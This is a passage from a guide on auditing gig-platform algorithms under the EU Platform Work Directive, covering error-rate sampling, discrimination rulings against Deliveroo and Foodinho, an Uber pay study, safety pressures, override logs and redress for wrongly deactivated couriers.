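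Workers can check the platform's list by asking for a copy of their personal data. Uber drivers who did so typically received 40 to 45 files (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). If one of a courier's files contained a column of risk scores, the representatives could ask why the list did not mention it.

The directive allows up to two years between evaluations, which is too long for most decisions. At Foodinho's 2022 rate, a platform would close more than 12,000 accounts in that time. A large platform could reasonably count blocks and complaints every week, re-decide a sample of deactivations every quarter and do the full evaluation once a year. A platform with 50 couriers can re-decide every deactivation.

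Some events should trigger a check straight away:

- a new model, or an update from the software's supplier
- a changed weight or threshold, such as the distance that raises a fraud flag
- expansion to a new city or a new kind of work
- a rise in complaints, or several successful complaints with the same cause
- an accident or a court ruling that points to a fault

The platform should set the thresholds in advance, because after a rise a manager can nearly always find an innocent explanation for it. Suppose the software blocks 100 of 5,000 riders in a normal week. If blocks are independent, chance alone will usually keep the number between about 80 and 120. If the software blocks 150 riders in the week after an update, someone should find out why.

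Slow changes are harder to notice. A block rate that rises by 3% a month, for example from 2.00% to 2.06%, will look normal each month but double in two years. The platform should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

The best time to check new software is before launch. The platform can keep a set of, say, 2,000 old cases and run each new version on it. If a new version changes the result in 60 cases, reviewers can decide those 60 by hand and see whether it has corrected mistakes or added them. The set needs new cases from time to time because couriers' work changes.

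### Drawing a sample and deciding the cases again

Suppose a platform deactivated 6,000 accounts last year. Reviewers check a random sample of 300 of these deactivations and find that 12 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%.

Another 300 cases would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% interval shows the range of error rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. One good way to calculate it is the Wilson method:

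interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.04), n is the number of cases (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. Among 6,000 deactivations, that means roughly 140 to 410 people wrongly lost their accounts. The platform should report the range as well as the 4%.

Finding no errors in the sample would not prove that there were none overall. If 1% of deactivations were wrong, affecting about 60 people, a random sample of 300 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

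A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. With 48 errors in 1,200 cases, the rate is still 4% and the interval is about 3.0% to 5.3%. At an hour per case, halving the width of the range takes 900 more hours of work. The total number of deactivations in the year has little effect on the range. A sample of 300 is nearly as informative about 60,000 decisions as about 6,000, so making more decisions doesn't justify a large platform in skipping this step.

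Sampling risky decisions more heavily often makes sense. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 deactivations were for suspected fraud and 5,000 for other reasons, and the platform draws 150 from each group. Reviewers find 15 wrong fraud decisions (10%) and 3 wrong decisions of other kinds (2%). Applying each rate to its own group gives an estimated 100 wrong decisions in each, or 200 out of 6,000 (3.3%). Dividing the 18 errors by the 300 sampled decisions would give 6%, which is too high because fraud cases make up half the sample but only a sixth of the deactivations.

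The sample has to come from the complete log, including decisions that the platform later reversed and decisions about workers who have since left. Managers should not choose the cases. The representatives' expert could supply the starting number for the random draw, so that nobody at the platform can repeat the draw until it produces a sample that favours the platform.

Two new reviewers, tested with planted cases, should then judge each case without seeing the earlier result. They need to judge separately whether the platform applied its rule correctly and whether the rule treated the worker fairly.

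Reviewers also need a category for cases they cannot decide. If 12 of the 300 decisions are wrong and another 30 files contain too little evidence to judge, between 4% and 14% of the decisions in the sample are wrong. If reviewers counted the 30 as correct, the platform could lower its reported error rate by keeping poor records.

### Why successful appeals are not enough

Counting successful appeals can misstate the system's error rate, though a platform may prefer this method because it has to handle appeals anyway. Suppose 240 of the 6,000 deactivations were wrong, an error rate of 4%, and that 400 workers appealed and 120 won. The success rate is 30%, but it covers only workers who thought an appeal was worthwhile. Successful appeals make up 2% of all deactivations, but that figure leaves out the 120 wrongly deactivated workers who never appealed or who lost.

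Appeals can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that of the 240 wrongly deactivated workers, 120 read the app's language well and 120 read it badly. If 80 of the first group win appeals and only 40 of the second do, the system will appear to make twice as many mistakes about fluent readers, even though it made the same number about each group.

Successful appeals still help show what goes wrong. Davide's complaint revealed the fault in the distance rule, which a random sample might have missed if the fault was rare. A platform can then search its log for every case in which the reported distance was smaller than the phone's margin of error.

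### Cases the system did not flag

Reviewers who sample only flagged accounts can check whether the flags were right, but they cannot find the workers the system missed. Those misses can matter for fairness as well as for catching fraud.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 new couriers and 10,000 long-standing ones, and 200 people in each group break the rules by lending out their accounts. The software catches 160 of the new couriers who do this and 40 of the long-standing ones. All 200 flags are correct, so reviewers who look only at flags will find no mistakes. But a new courier who lends out an account is four times as likely to be caught as a long-standing one. If most of the new couriers are migrants, the platform may have a discrimination problem.

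If reviewers sampled 2,000 unflagged accounts from each group, they would find on average about 8 account lenders among the new couriers and 32 among the long-standing ones, provided they could recognise the lenders from the records.

If a platform pays extra for long waits at restaurants, workers will complain about some of the waits that the software fails to record, but probably not most. To find the others, reviewers can sample orders with no waiting payment and compare the time the courier arrived at the restaurant with the time they collected the food.

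Checking unflagged accounts means examining people whom nobody suspects. Reviewers should work from existing records with names removed, and the platform should not use the check to search for offenders.

### When the rule itself discriminates

At both Deliveroo and Foodinho, Italian courts found discrimination in ranking rules that worked as designed.

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their sessions on Mondays. The 15% with the best statistics got into the calendar at 11 a.m., the next 25% at 3 p.m. and everyone else at 5 p.m. The statistics measured reliability and participation over a rider's last 14 working days. A rider's reliability fell if they did not log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked session. Participation depended on working between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

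A rider who gave evidence for the unions said he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. These were only his estimates, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice. The rider also said that late cancellations had once cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him down to the third group.

In an order dated 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) held that this booking system was indirectly discriminatory. Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. The case was mainly about strikes, because Italian law protects union activity as an expression of personal beliefs. Deliveroo's software treated a striking rider the same as one who failed to turn up for no good reason.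 The judge applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill or disabled, or who had to look after a sick child.

Deliveroo said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why riders missed sessions. But its witness said that staff could correct a rider's statistics after an accident that ruled out consecutive shifts, or after the app had crashed. The judge concluded that the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to. Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000, even though it had stopped using the ranking two months earlier.

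Evaluators of other systems should ask for the list of situations in which staff may correct a score by hand, and check which legally protected reasons for absence are missing from it.

In November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) reached a similar conclusion about Foodinho's excellence score. Counting deliveries and high-demand hours disadvantaged riders who could not work as much because of their age, a disability or their family circumstances. The high-demand hours, where Marta had lost 0.21 of her 0.30 points, also disadvantaged Jewish riders who observe the Sabbath. The no-show parameter penalised strikers. Foodinho pointed out that this parameter made up only 5% of the score, but the court still found it discriminatory.

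Foodinho also argued that few slots ever filled up. The court replied that a rare disadvantage is still a disadvantage, and that choosing one's hours first is valuable in itself. This seems right, but the ruling leaves open the harder question of whether a business need could justify the score. Foodinho defended the score as a protection for other riders and did not explain why the business needed it. A platform might have a stronger case if it could prove that it would otherwise run short of riders on Saturday nights, but it would still have to show that no milder rule would work.

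The unions lost on one point, their claim that Foodinho discriminated by geographical origin by allowing eight failed selfie checks in Palermo, six in Padua and 18 in L'Aquila. The court reasoned that riders in different cities do not compete with each other and that the limits reflected how much account lending the company had found. The unions had not asked the court to decide whether the software rejected some faces more often than others, as Manjang had alleged of Uber Eats' software, but an evaluation should test this.

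Neither court required the unions to name a rider who had lost work. Evaluators should therefore not dismiss a risk just because nobody has complained about it. The Palermo unions also asked for an order making Foodinho assess the impact of its automated systems, but the court found no legal basis for such an order. The directive now requires platforms to carry out a similar evaluation.

### Comparing groups of workers

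The simplest statistical test compares how often an outcome occurs in different groups. Suppose a platform has 400 riders aged 50 or over and blocks 60 of them in a year (15%). It also has 3,600 younger riders and blocks 288 of them (8%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 10.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This doesn't yet prove discrimination. Older riders might carry more cash, for example, and so hit the cash limit more often. The evaluators should compare riders in the same city with similar hours, and re-decide a sample of blocks from each age group. If 3% of the blocks on younger riders are wrong but 9% of the blocks on older riders are, the platform has a more serious problem.

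When evaluators compare groups of workers, a good rule is to adjust for a difference only if the platform could lawfully use it to treat people differently. For example, comparing only Foodinho riders who worked the same number of weekend dinner shifts would have largely removed the disadvantage for parents and observant Jews from the figures, even though those shifts were the reason for it.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If 20 comparisons involve no real difference, about one will still look significant at the usual 5% level. The platform and the representatives should agree on the most important comparisons beforehand, and check any unexpected result against the next quarter's data. In a small group, a real difference may not show up in the statistics, so it is better to read every case. A platform for remote work with only 15 wheelchair users could do this for all of them.

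### When the platform does not know who belongs to a group

Platforms usually know a worker's age and often their sex, but not their religion or whether they have a disability. Article 7 of the directive forbids them to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation. Guessing ethnicity from surnames for a separate fairness study would carry considerable legal risk, although a platform might argue that the ban doesn't cover it. It would also produce poor data, and there are better methods.

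One way to check the outputs is to test the rule on invented people. For example, two riders in Florence might have identical records, except that one never works on Saturdays before nightfall. In June that rider would miss the Saturday dinner slots, and so would work 12 high-demand hours over four weeks instead of 24. Under the old excellence score, this would have lowered the rider's score by 0.43 points, even before counting the lost deliveries. The evaluators can run the same test for a rider who has flu for a week or joins a strike, and none of these tests requires personal data.

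Testing face recognition requires real faces, but they don't have to belong to the platform's workers. The platform can pay volunteers who describe their own skin colour and ethnic background, and compare how often the software wrongly rejects people from each group. The volunteers should use ordinary phones in poor light, because couriers often have to take their selfies outside at night.

A union or a university can run a voluntary survey to check allocation and pay. Workers give the researchers a copy of their platform data, state the characteristics they are willing to share and consent explicitly to this use. The researchers give the platform only group totals and leave out the smallest groups so that nobody can identify individuals. The directive helps by requiring channels through which representatives can contact workers without the platform reading the messages.

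Volunteers may not be typical of the platform's workers, but comparing their average hours and block rates with the platform's overall figures gives some idea of how much they differ.

### Pay and allocation: the Uber study

Having a reviewer decide individual cases again works badly for checking pay. A reviewer can tell whether a courier was at the right door, but if the platform sets a separate price for each trip, the reviewer can't tell whether £8.40 was the correct price for one of them. The effects of the pricing are visible only across thousands of trips.

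Uber's British drivers used to receive a fare based on time and distance, minus a fixed commission of 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber began to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which it calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data.

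The study used records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, which the drivers had obtained from Uber through data access requests. The records had no number linking a trip to its payment, so the researchers matched them by time. They also held a session with 15 drivers, whose questions helped them decide what to measure.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
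|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it does not. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, and an evaluation that leaves out waiting time would miss it. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

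Uber kept more money even though its mean share stayed at 25%. This can happen when Uber takes a larger share of more expensive trips, which is the pattern the study found in the real data. In an invented example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40 total, which is 32.5%.

Averages also hid differences between drivers. Of the 114 with complete records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar working hours and experience. Those who earned more had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, but this explained little of the gap.

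The study has important limits. Its 258 volunteers are a tiny share of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more problems than most. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time as the pricing, so the study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Fare data was missing for the year before the change, so the £8.47 figure comes from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic. The researchers do not mention adjusting it for inflation.

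The finding about predictability is the weakest. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, and they concluded that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. But models trained on trips from 2017 and 2019 explained about 83% of the variation in pay in 2024. Uber also changed how it recorded fares in 2022, which may partly explain the failure.

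Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said its average share had been stable for several years and that drivers see what a trip pays before they accept it. The study's mean supports the claim about Uber's average share. Drivers do see the pay in advance, but this doesn't rebut the finding about hourly pay, because a driver who turns down a bad offer waits unpaid for the next one.

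The dispute reached court in September 2026, when a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange brought a collective action in Amsterdam for about 240,000 drivers, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kierowcy Ubera z Polski stawiają zarzuty. Właśnie dołączyli do pozwu przeciwko gigantowi* (2026). The foundation alleges that Uber's algorithm uses drivers' past behaviour to estimate the lowest pay each will accept. Uber says pay depends on the trip, the traffic, and supply and demand. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the company categorically rejects the allegations.

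A platform has data on all its drivers, so it is much better placed than outsiders to test an allegation that drivers who accept low fares are later offered less. It could compare offers for similar trips in the same area at the same hour, checking whether drivers who had accepted many low fares the month before were offered less than other drivers. If they consistently were, the platform would have to explain why.

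A platform also knows exactly when it introduced a change in each city. Suppose hourly pay falls from £20 to £18 in cities with the new pricing and from £20 to £19 in cities that don't have it yet. The new pricing probably accounts for about £1 of the fall, if pay in the two groups of cities had been moving in parallel before the change.

Evaluators should test trip allocation separately. Drivers in the Oxford session suspected that they got fewer offers after turning down trips. To check this, evaluators can compare how long drivers wait for an offer after refusing a trip and after completing one, in the same place and at the same hour. They should also compare the value of the offers, since a driver may get plenty of trips that are short and badly paid.

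Under Article 17 of the directive, representatives can ask platforms for average hours and income. They should also ask how these vary among workers, because an average would not have shown that most of the Uber drivers lost money while some gained.

### Safety and pressure at work

Article 12 bans undue pressure on workers and requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems increase the risk of accidents, mental strain or physical injury, and to take preventive measures. The article covers only employees, but a platform that uses the same app for all its workers has good reason to check it for all of them.

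Delivery times are a good place to start. Suppose the app allows 12 minutes for a delivery of 4.2 km, and the courier needs three of them to lock the bike and climb the stairs. To cover the distance in the remaining nine minutes, the courier must average 28 km/h. The motor of a standard electric bicycle in the EU stops helping at 25 km/h, and stopping at traffic lights lowers the average further. The evaluators should count how many deliveries had deadlines that a careful rider could not have met, and check whether lateness affects pay, scores or future offers.

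Bonuses can create similar pressure. If couriers get extra money for a twentieth delivery before midnight, their speed and accidents in the last half hour may be more informative than averages for the whole shift. Reported accidents will understate the risk if couriers fear being blocked for reporting them, so the representatives should also ask couriers about near misses.

Evaluators should look at weather too, because allocation software may offer more work in a storm or a heatwave, when demand is high. In August 2025 a Milan judge issued an interim order requiring Foodinho to give riders money for water and items such as hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The company later asked to limit these duties, for example to days above 32°C, but the court held that Foodinho had used the wrong procedure.

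That order was part of the case brought by the safety representative for Palermo and Trapani. He had asked Foodinho to show him its risk assessment and to consult him about dangers including the stress caused by ranking and slot booking. He said the company sent only an incomplete extract, and sent it late. Foodinho replied that the riders were self-employed and that it had abolished slots and scores in May 2025. In December the Tribunale di Milano upheld his claim. Safety law still applied because riders continued to receive their orders through an automated system that the company ran.

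A platform that drops a score should assess how much stress the replacement causes. Under free login, riders no longer have to protect a ranking, but they may stay out longer because they cannot tell when the next order will come. Evaluators can compare riders' breaks, late-night work and total hours logged in before and after the change, and ask riders how they are sleeping.

### Reporting the results

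The report should give, for each type of decision, the number of decisions, the sample size, the number of errors and the interval. It should also describe the group comparisons, including those that showed no difference, and any early checks since the last evaluation. For each problem, it should name the person responsible for fixing it and give a date for the fix. If the representatives disagree with a conclusion, the report should include their objection.

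Platforms should measure accuracy separately for each type of decision. Suppose a platform made 54,000 blocks, of which 360 were wrong, and 6,000 deactivations, of which 240 were wrong. It could truthfully report that 99% of its decisions were correct, even though one in 25 people who lost their accounts should have kept them.

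## Recording deviations

A deviation is a case in which the human decision differs from the system's assessment, or in which an output differs from what the rules or the facts require. The best time to record the cause of a deviation is while a reviewer has the case open. A periodic evaluation may show that 4% of a platform's deactivations were wrong, but the platform can't prevent more wrong deactivations without knowing what caused these.

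### Seven kinds of deviation

| Kind | Example | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The map shows a restaurant 500 m from its real address | Whoever maintains the map |
| Wrong inference from correct data | The software treats a phone 180 m from the door as a sign of fraud, although the reading could be 200 m out | The developers |
| Misapplied rule | Riders may cancel a slot until a minute before it starts, but the software counts a cancellation ten minutes before as a no-show | The developers |
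| Unlawful or unfair rule | A rider's score falls because she stayed at home with a sick child | Whoever sets the rules, and the workers' representatives |
| Missing context | Police had closed the road, and the system had no data on this | The reviewers, who may see similar cases that day |
| Discretionary exception | A rider did carry too much cash, but for the first time in four years, so the reviewer sends a warning instead of imposing a block | Whoever sets the rules, if such exceptions become common |
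| Reviewer's mistake | A reviewer misreads the expiry date on a licence and restores the account | Whoever trains the reviewers |

If the log doesn't separate the reasons for overrides, the platform may make the wrong correction. Suppose reviewers overturn 120 "not delivered" flags in a month. They overturn 60 because a shopping centre is in the wrong place on the map, 30 because phone locations were imprecise, 20 as exceptions for first offences and 10 by mistake. A manager who sees only "120 overrides" might conclude that the rule is too strict and raise the distance that triggers a flag from 100 m to 300 m. That would prevent most of the flags caused by imprecise phone locations, but the shopping centre would still be in the wrong place on the map, and the software would miss some couriers who had kept the food.

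Hospitals have a similar problem. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper divides overrides into five kinds. A clinician may know something missing from the patient's record, disagree with the recommendation based on the same facts, lack time, have to follow a hospital protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation.

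Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject a heart drug because they are unsure how to start patients on it. Software that counts every rejection as evidence against the drug will stop recommending a treatment that works. The proposal comes from people who work on a live system and are still testing its predictions, but the same problem could arise on a gig platform. Reviewers who can't recognise a faked location may clear every such flag, which would make the flags look useless.

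Singh and colleagues point out that clinicians don't label an override as the result of their own lack of skill. Platform reviewers won't choose "my mistake" from a list either, because if they had noticed the mistake, they would have decided differently. A second reviewer has to add that code later and leave the first reviewer's code visible. The log should also allow more than one code per case. Davide, for example, lost his account both because the software ignored the phone's margin of error and because the first reviewer never opened the support chat.

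### What the log should contain

Samira, an invented courier in Bologna, stops for 24 minutes on the way to a customer on Tuesday 9 March 2027. The software flags her, a reviewer agrees with the flag and blocks her account, and she complains the next day.

| Field | What it is for | Samira's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Lets someone repeat the calculation | Long-stop rule 4.2; flags scores above 0.75 |
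| Inputs as they stood | Preserves the data even if somebody later corrects it | Order collected at 7.12 p.m. Phone stationary from 7.19 to 7.43 p.m. Order delivered at 7.51 p.m. Two earlier long stops in 90 days. |
| System assessment and confidence | Shows what the reviewer had to judge | Possible misuse of an order; score 0.81 out of 1; proposed block of three days |
| First judgement | Shows whether the assessment changed the reviewer's mind | Unclear |
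| Human decision | Separates agreement, partial change and override | Agreed; account blocked at 8.20 p.m. |
| Reason code and free text | Allows counting, and explains the individual case | "No evidence against the flag." Long stop, no explanation from the courier. |
| Evidence seen | Shows what the reviewer could have based the decision on | Location record and order times. Support chat not opened. |
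| Time spent | Helps to find rushed reviews | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Reviewer | Shows who can explain the decision | R-07, who can restore accounts without approval |
| Outcome of any contest | Shows whether the decision survived | R-12 overturned the block on 11 March. Codes: missing context; reviewer's mistake. A broken-down train had kept a level crossing closed until 7.42 p.m. Samira had reported this in the support chat at 7.25 p.m. |
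| Remedy | Shows whether the worker got back what she had lost | Access restored at 10.15 a.m. on 11 March; €96 paid for lost work; flag removed from her record |

The software can fill in most of this automatically, so the reviewer has to add only the two judgements, a code and a sentence. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the AI Act, treats it as a fault if staff keep the log by hand or record only a sample. It also checks for a link to the system's version and for basic fields, which include the time, the output and the operator but not the reviewer's reasons.

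A score of 0.81 would mean an 81% chance that Samira had misused the order only if somebody had checked that about 81% of flags with similar scores turn out to be correct. The log makes this check possible because it holds both the scores and the eventual outcomes.

The reviewer has to enter a first judgement before seeing the automated assessment. A tool described in *DOCUEVAL* (2025) enforces this order by showing the AI's evaluation of a document only after reviewers have evaluated it themselves. It then displays the two versions side by side and highlights the differences.

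The reviewer field needs a value for decisions that no person reviewed. Foodinho's expert tried to show that people carried out the company's deactivations by searching for records with an employee's email address in a particular format. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali noted that this search left out any account the software might have closed by itself, so it could not show whether there were any.

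There seems to be no established standard for recording overrides on gig platforms. The nearest thing is a general draft from June 2026, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), which proposes a common format for work that people and AI systems do together. The format stores each override as a record of exactly what the person changed and why, in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. A digital fingerprint reveals any later tampering. The format also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from a case that ran out of time. Gig platforms need this distinction too, because a flag that nobody looked at before the deadline should not be logged as confirmed.

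The draft is still at version 0.2, and its designers advise companies that need a stable format to wait for version 1.0. A platform can adopt the main ideas without the software.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends telling workers who did what, when, and on what information. Its model notice for a deactivated courier gives the job titles of the people involved and how long each team spent on the review. A platform with a log like Samira's could produce such a notice almost automatically. Samira's notice would have shown that the reviewer spent less than two minutes on the case and did not read her message.

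### Why agreements belong in the log

The reviewer in Samira's case first agreed with the system. A log of overrides alone would not have included the case until she complained, and would never have included it if she had given up. If reviewers overturn 60 of 100 wrong flags, such a log omits the 40 they agreed with, which are the ones that leave innocent people without work.

Some agreements are also better evidence than others that a recommendation was right. Singh and colleagues compare an experienced doctor who checks a patient's blood results before accepting a recommendation with a junior colleague who accepts 95% of all recommendations. Both decisions appear in the log as acceptances, but the junior doctor's is almost no evidence that the recommendation was right.

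Asking reviewers for a short reason when they agree also helps auditors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, and two codes would make that sample more useful. "Other evidence supports the flag" means the reviewer found something, such as a photo or a message. "No evidence against the flag" may mean only that the reviewer didn't look, so auditors should sample more of those cases. Choosing a code and typing a few words might take 15 seconds. For 60,000 cases a year, that comes to 250 hours, or less than a sixth of one full-time job.

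Other fields record far more than this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats documentation as part of making the decision and gives air traffic control as an example. Control centres log every action a controller takes, including conversations with pilots. This level of detail is proportionate when a mistake can bring down an aircraft. It would be reasonable for a platform to record every decision its reviewers make, though recording all their conversations would be excessive.

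### Reason codes and the death of Sebastian Galassi

Reason codes let a platform count causes without reading thousands of comments, but a list contains only the reasons somebody thought of in advance. Foodinho's list had no entry for a death, so an employee closed the account of Sebastian Galassi, a rider killed in Florence, under "other".

According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the accident happened on 1 October 2022, and Glovo's staff received a news agency report about it on the evening of 2 October. At 9.01 the next morning, a manager told an employee to do "as for the others", disable the account and leave a note in the description. The system required the employee to enter a reason.

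The system then emailed Galassi that it had deactivated his account for failure to comply with the terms and conditions, and that it was sometimes necessary to act when a user did not behave properly. His family made the email public. The employee had not known how the system generated such emails, because the Spanish parent company was responsible for them.

Glovo said publicly that the message had gone out by mistake, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. Foodinho told the data protection authority that the cause was human error, because the employee's change to the account had not matched any of the cases the system covered. The authority rejected this explanation because the company's system sent the same message after every change of status, whatever the reason.

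The AI Incident Database lists the main cause as "AI", which is also not very helpful, because sending a fixed email does not require AI. The authority's explanation is the most useful of the three because it identifies something the company could change. In terms of the seven kinds, the rule for sending messages was itself at fault. A log of overrides would not have shown this fault, because no reviewer had disagreed with a system assessment.

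The message did not depend on the code, so Galassi's family would have received the same email even if the list had included "death". The note in the description could not prevent the email either, because the system did not connect the two. Each code needs its own message, and "other" should hold back any automatic message until a person has written or approved one.

The list should also cover events that are nobody's fault, such as a serious accident, a stolen phone or a worker's own request to leave. Someone should read all the "other" entries every month and add a code for any reason that recurs. The authority took the manager's words "as for the others" as a sign that the company had already handled similar cases the same way. Nobody could have counted those cases if staff had also filed them under "other".

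Foodinho's list also included reasons that should not have been there, such as "many reassignments", for riders who often turned down or gave up orders. The company said it did not use this reason in Italy, where the law forbids excluding riders from a platform for declining work. But its staff had recorded "reassignments" as the reason for disconnecting riders. Some staff may have picked the wrong entry, but the authority took the records at face value. That was reasonable, because a company can hardly expect others to disregard the reasons its own staff recorded. In February 2024 Foodinho said it had removed this reason and several others that it did not use in Italy.

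The same month, it sent the authority a draft message for accidents. It had still not introduced the message in November, when the authority fined it €5 million for this and many other breaches and gave it 60 days to rewrite its messages.

### How long to keep the log

Workers who contest a decision and people who evaluate the system both need a record of the decision. But the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for the purpose it is processing them for. Foodinho has had trouble with both record-keeping and the limit on retention.

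In 2024 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali objected that Foodinho kept most data about riders, including their scores, for ten years after they left. The company kept phone calls and chats for 36 months. It cited tax law, social security law and the time limits for lawsuits. The authority replied that Foodinho had to explain, for each kind of data, which purpose or law required the period, and that usefulness to the company was not enough. It also rejected a new one-year limit for location data because Foodinho had not connected the limit to a purpose, so choosing a short retention period is not enough to make it lawful.

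Fourteen months later, Foodinho had the opposite problem in a Milan case, because it had deleted its shift data. Four riders were suing it over pay and contributions from 2019 to 2025, and the judge had ordered it to produce the data. LaPresse's *Glovo in tribunale* (2026) reports that the company said it had deleted the data on its privacy adviser's instructions. The riders' lawyer pointed out that the company had produced the same kind of data in another Milan case, registered in 2025. The authority's 2024 decision does not justify deleting everything, because it told Foodinho to set retention periods that fitted each purpose.

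A platform can avoid both problems by dividing up the log:

| Part of the log | Suggested period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed location data behind a flag that a reviewer dismissed | Three months | Late complaints from customers or workers |
| Full entry for a block, a deactivation or withheld pay | Until the worker can no longer bring a claim | Proving what happened and who decided |
| Any entry involved in a complaint or lawsuit | Until the case is finally over | Evidence for both sides |
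| Codes, scores and outcomes, without names, routes or free text | Four years | Comparing two successive evaluations |
| Statistics on individual reviewers | One year | Training |

Time limits for claims differ between countries, so a platform working in several will need several retention periods. If it kept all records for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, three-quarters of the decisions would be missing from the evaluation that the Platform Work Directive requires every two years. Removing names does not always make data anonymous. Foodinho stored location data under each courier's ID number, and anyone who can match the number to a person can still follow that person's movements.

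### Who can see the log and what they may use it for

A detailed log can harm the workers it should protect. Samira's entry lists two earlier long stops, which may have raised her score. If her wait at the level crossing were counted as a third, that mistake would make another flag more likely. The platform should therefore keep the record of a cleared flag but prevent the software from using it against the worker.

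Free text can also reveal too much. A reviewer who writes "stopped because of an epileptic seizure" puts a diagnosis in a file that colleagues may read for years. "Health reason, evidence checked" is usually enough. The supporting document can stay in a separate file that only the people handling the case can open.

At Foodinho, 321 people could open the live map of riders, 256 of them at outside call centres. The authority found no sign that the company had assessed whether so many needed access. In the deviation log, reviewers need to see the cases they are working on, and evaluators need to see coded entries without names. The platform should also record who opens each entry and check at least twice a year who still has access.

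The log also records what reviewers do, including which evidence they opened, because a court may ask for proof that they made a real decision. The directive forbids punishing reviewers for disagreeing with the software, but a manager who can sort them by override rate can easily find and punish those who disagree most. Managers should see only figures for the whole team, and only the people responsible for training and quality should see figures for individual reviewers.

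Public authorities may also want the data. In its September 2026 opinion on Italy's draft platform work decree, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali asked for clearer rules on which data authorities may use, for what purposes, and how far they may reuse it, according to Key4biz's *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali*. Such limits matter because workers may explain less about an illness or a family problem if they don't know who will read the log.

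## Correcting the decision and the system

Restoring an account usually doesn't fix the fault that closed it. Davide got his account back, but the fraud rule still ignored the margin of error in phone locations and could have flagged him again that evening. The platform also had to find other couriers with the same problem, fix the rule and check that the fix worked.

### Putting the worker right

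Davide has recovered his lost pay, but the mistaken closure of his account may also have cost him a bonus for completing a certain number of deliveries that month, or lowered a score that depends on recent work. The platform should list every system that uses an account's status or history and correct Davide's entry in each. If it passed the fraud flag on to a fleet company, it should send the correction there too.

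Until developers have changed the rule, reviewers also need a temporary instruction, such as not to block a courier because of distance alone if the phone's location has a margin of error of more than 100 m. A manager can write that instruction in an hour, while changing the software may take weeks.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to rectify decisions that infringe workers' rights, but this may not cover every mistake. For example, a platform might admit that it was wrong about Davide's delivery but argue that his contract let it close his account anyway. Adams-Prassl proposes a wider right in *Regulating AI at Work*, which would require employers to rectify a decision if the facts or reasons behind it were wrong. Platforms should adopt that standard without waiting for a law, because a false accusation costs a courier the same income whatever the contract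 allows.

### Finding others with the same problem

The search should go back to the day the faulty rule went live, which the log's version history will show. Suppose the distance rule started in March 2026 and has raised 900 flags. In 260 of them, the courier could have been within 100 m of the address, given the phone's margin of error. Those 260 flags led to 70 blocks and 30 closures.

A reviewer has to decide each of the 100 cases afresh, because a bad rule can still flag a dishonest courier by chance. Suppose the reviewer finds that 55 decisions were wrong and that other evidence supports 25. The remaining 20 files contain too little evidence to tell. The platform should reverse those 20 decisions as well, since it took away people's income on evidence it cannot now produce. This may reinstate some dishonest couriers, but the repaired rule may catch them if they cheat again.

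Workers should not have to apply for any of this. Couriers who lost their accounts last summer no longer open the app, so the platform should email them and phone those who don't reply. Under Article 18 of the directive, people keep their right to redress, including compensation, after they stop working for the platform. For short blocks, the platform can automatically pay each worker's average daily earnings and let anyone who lost more claim the difference.

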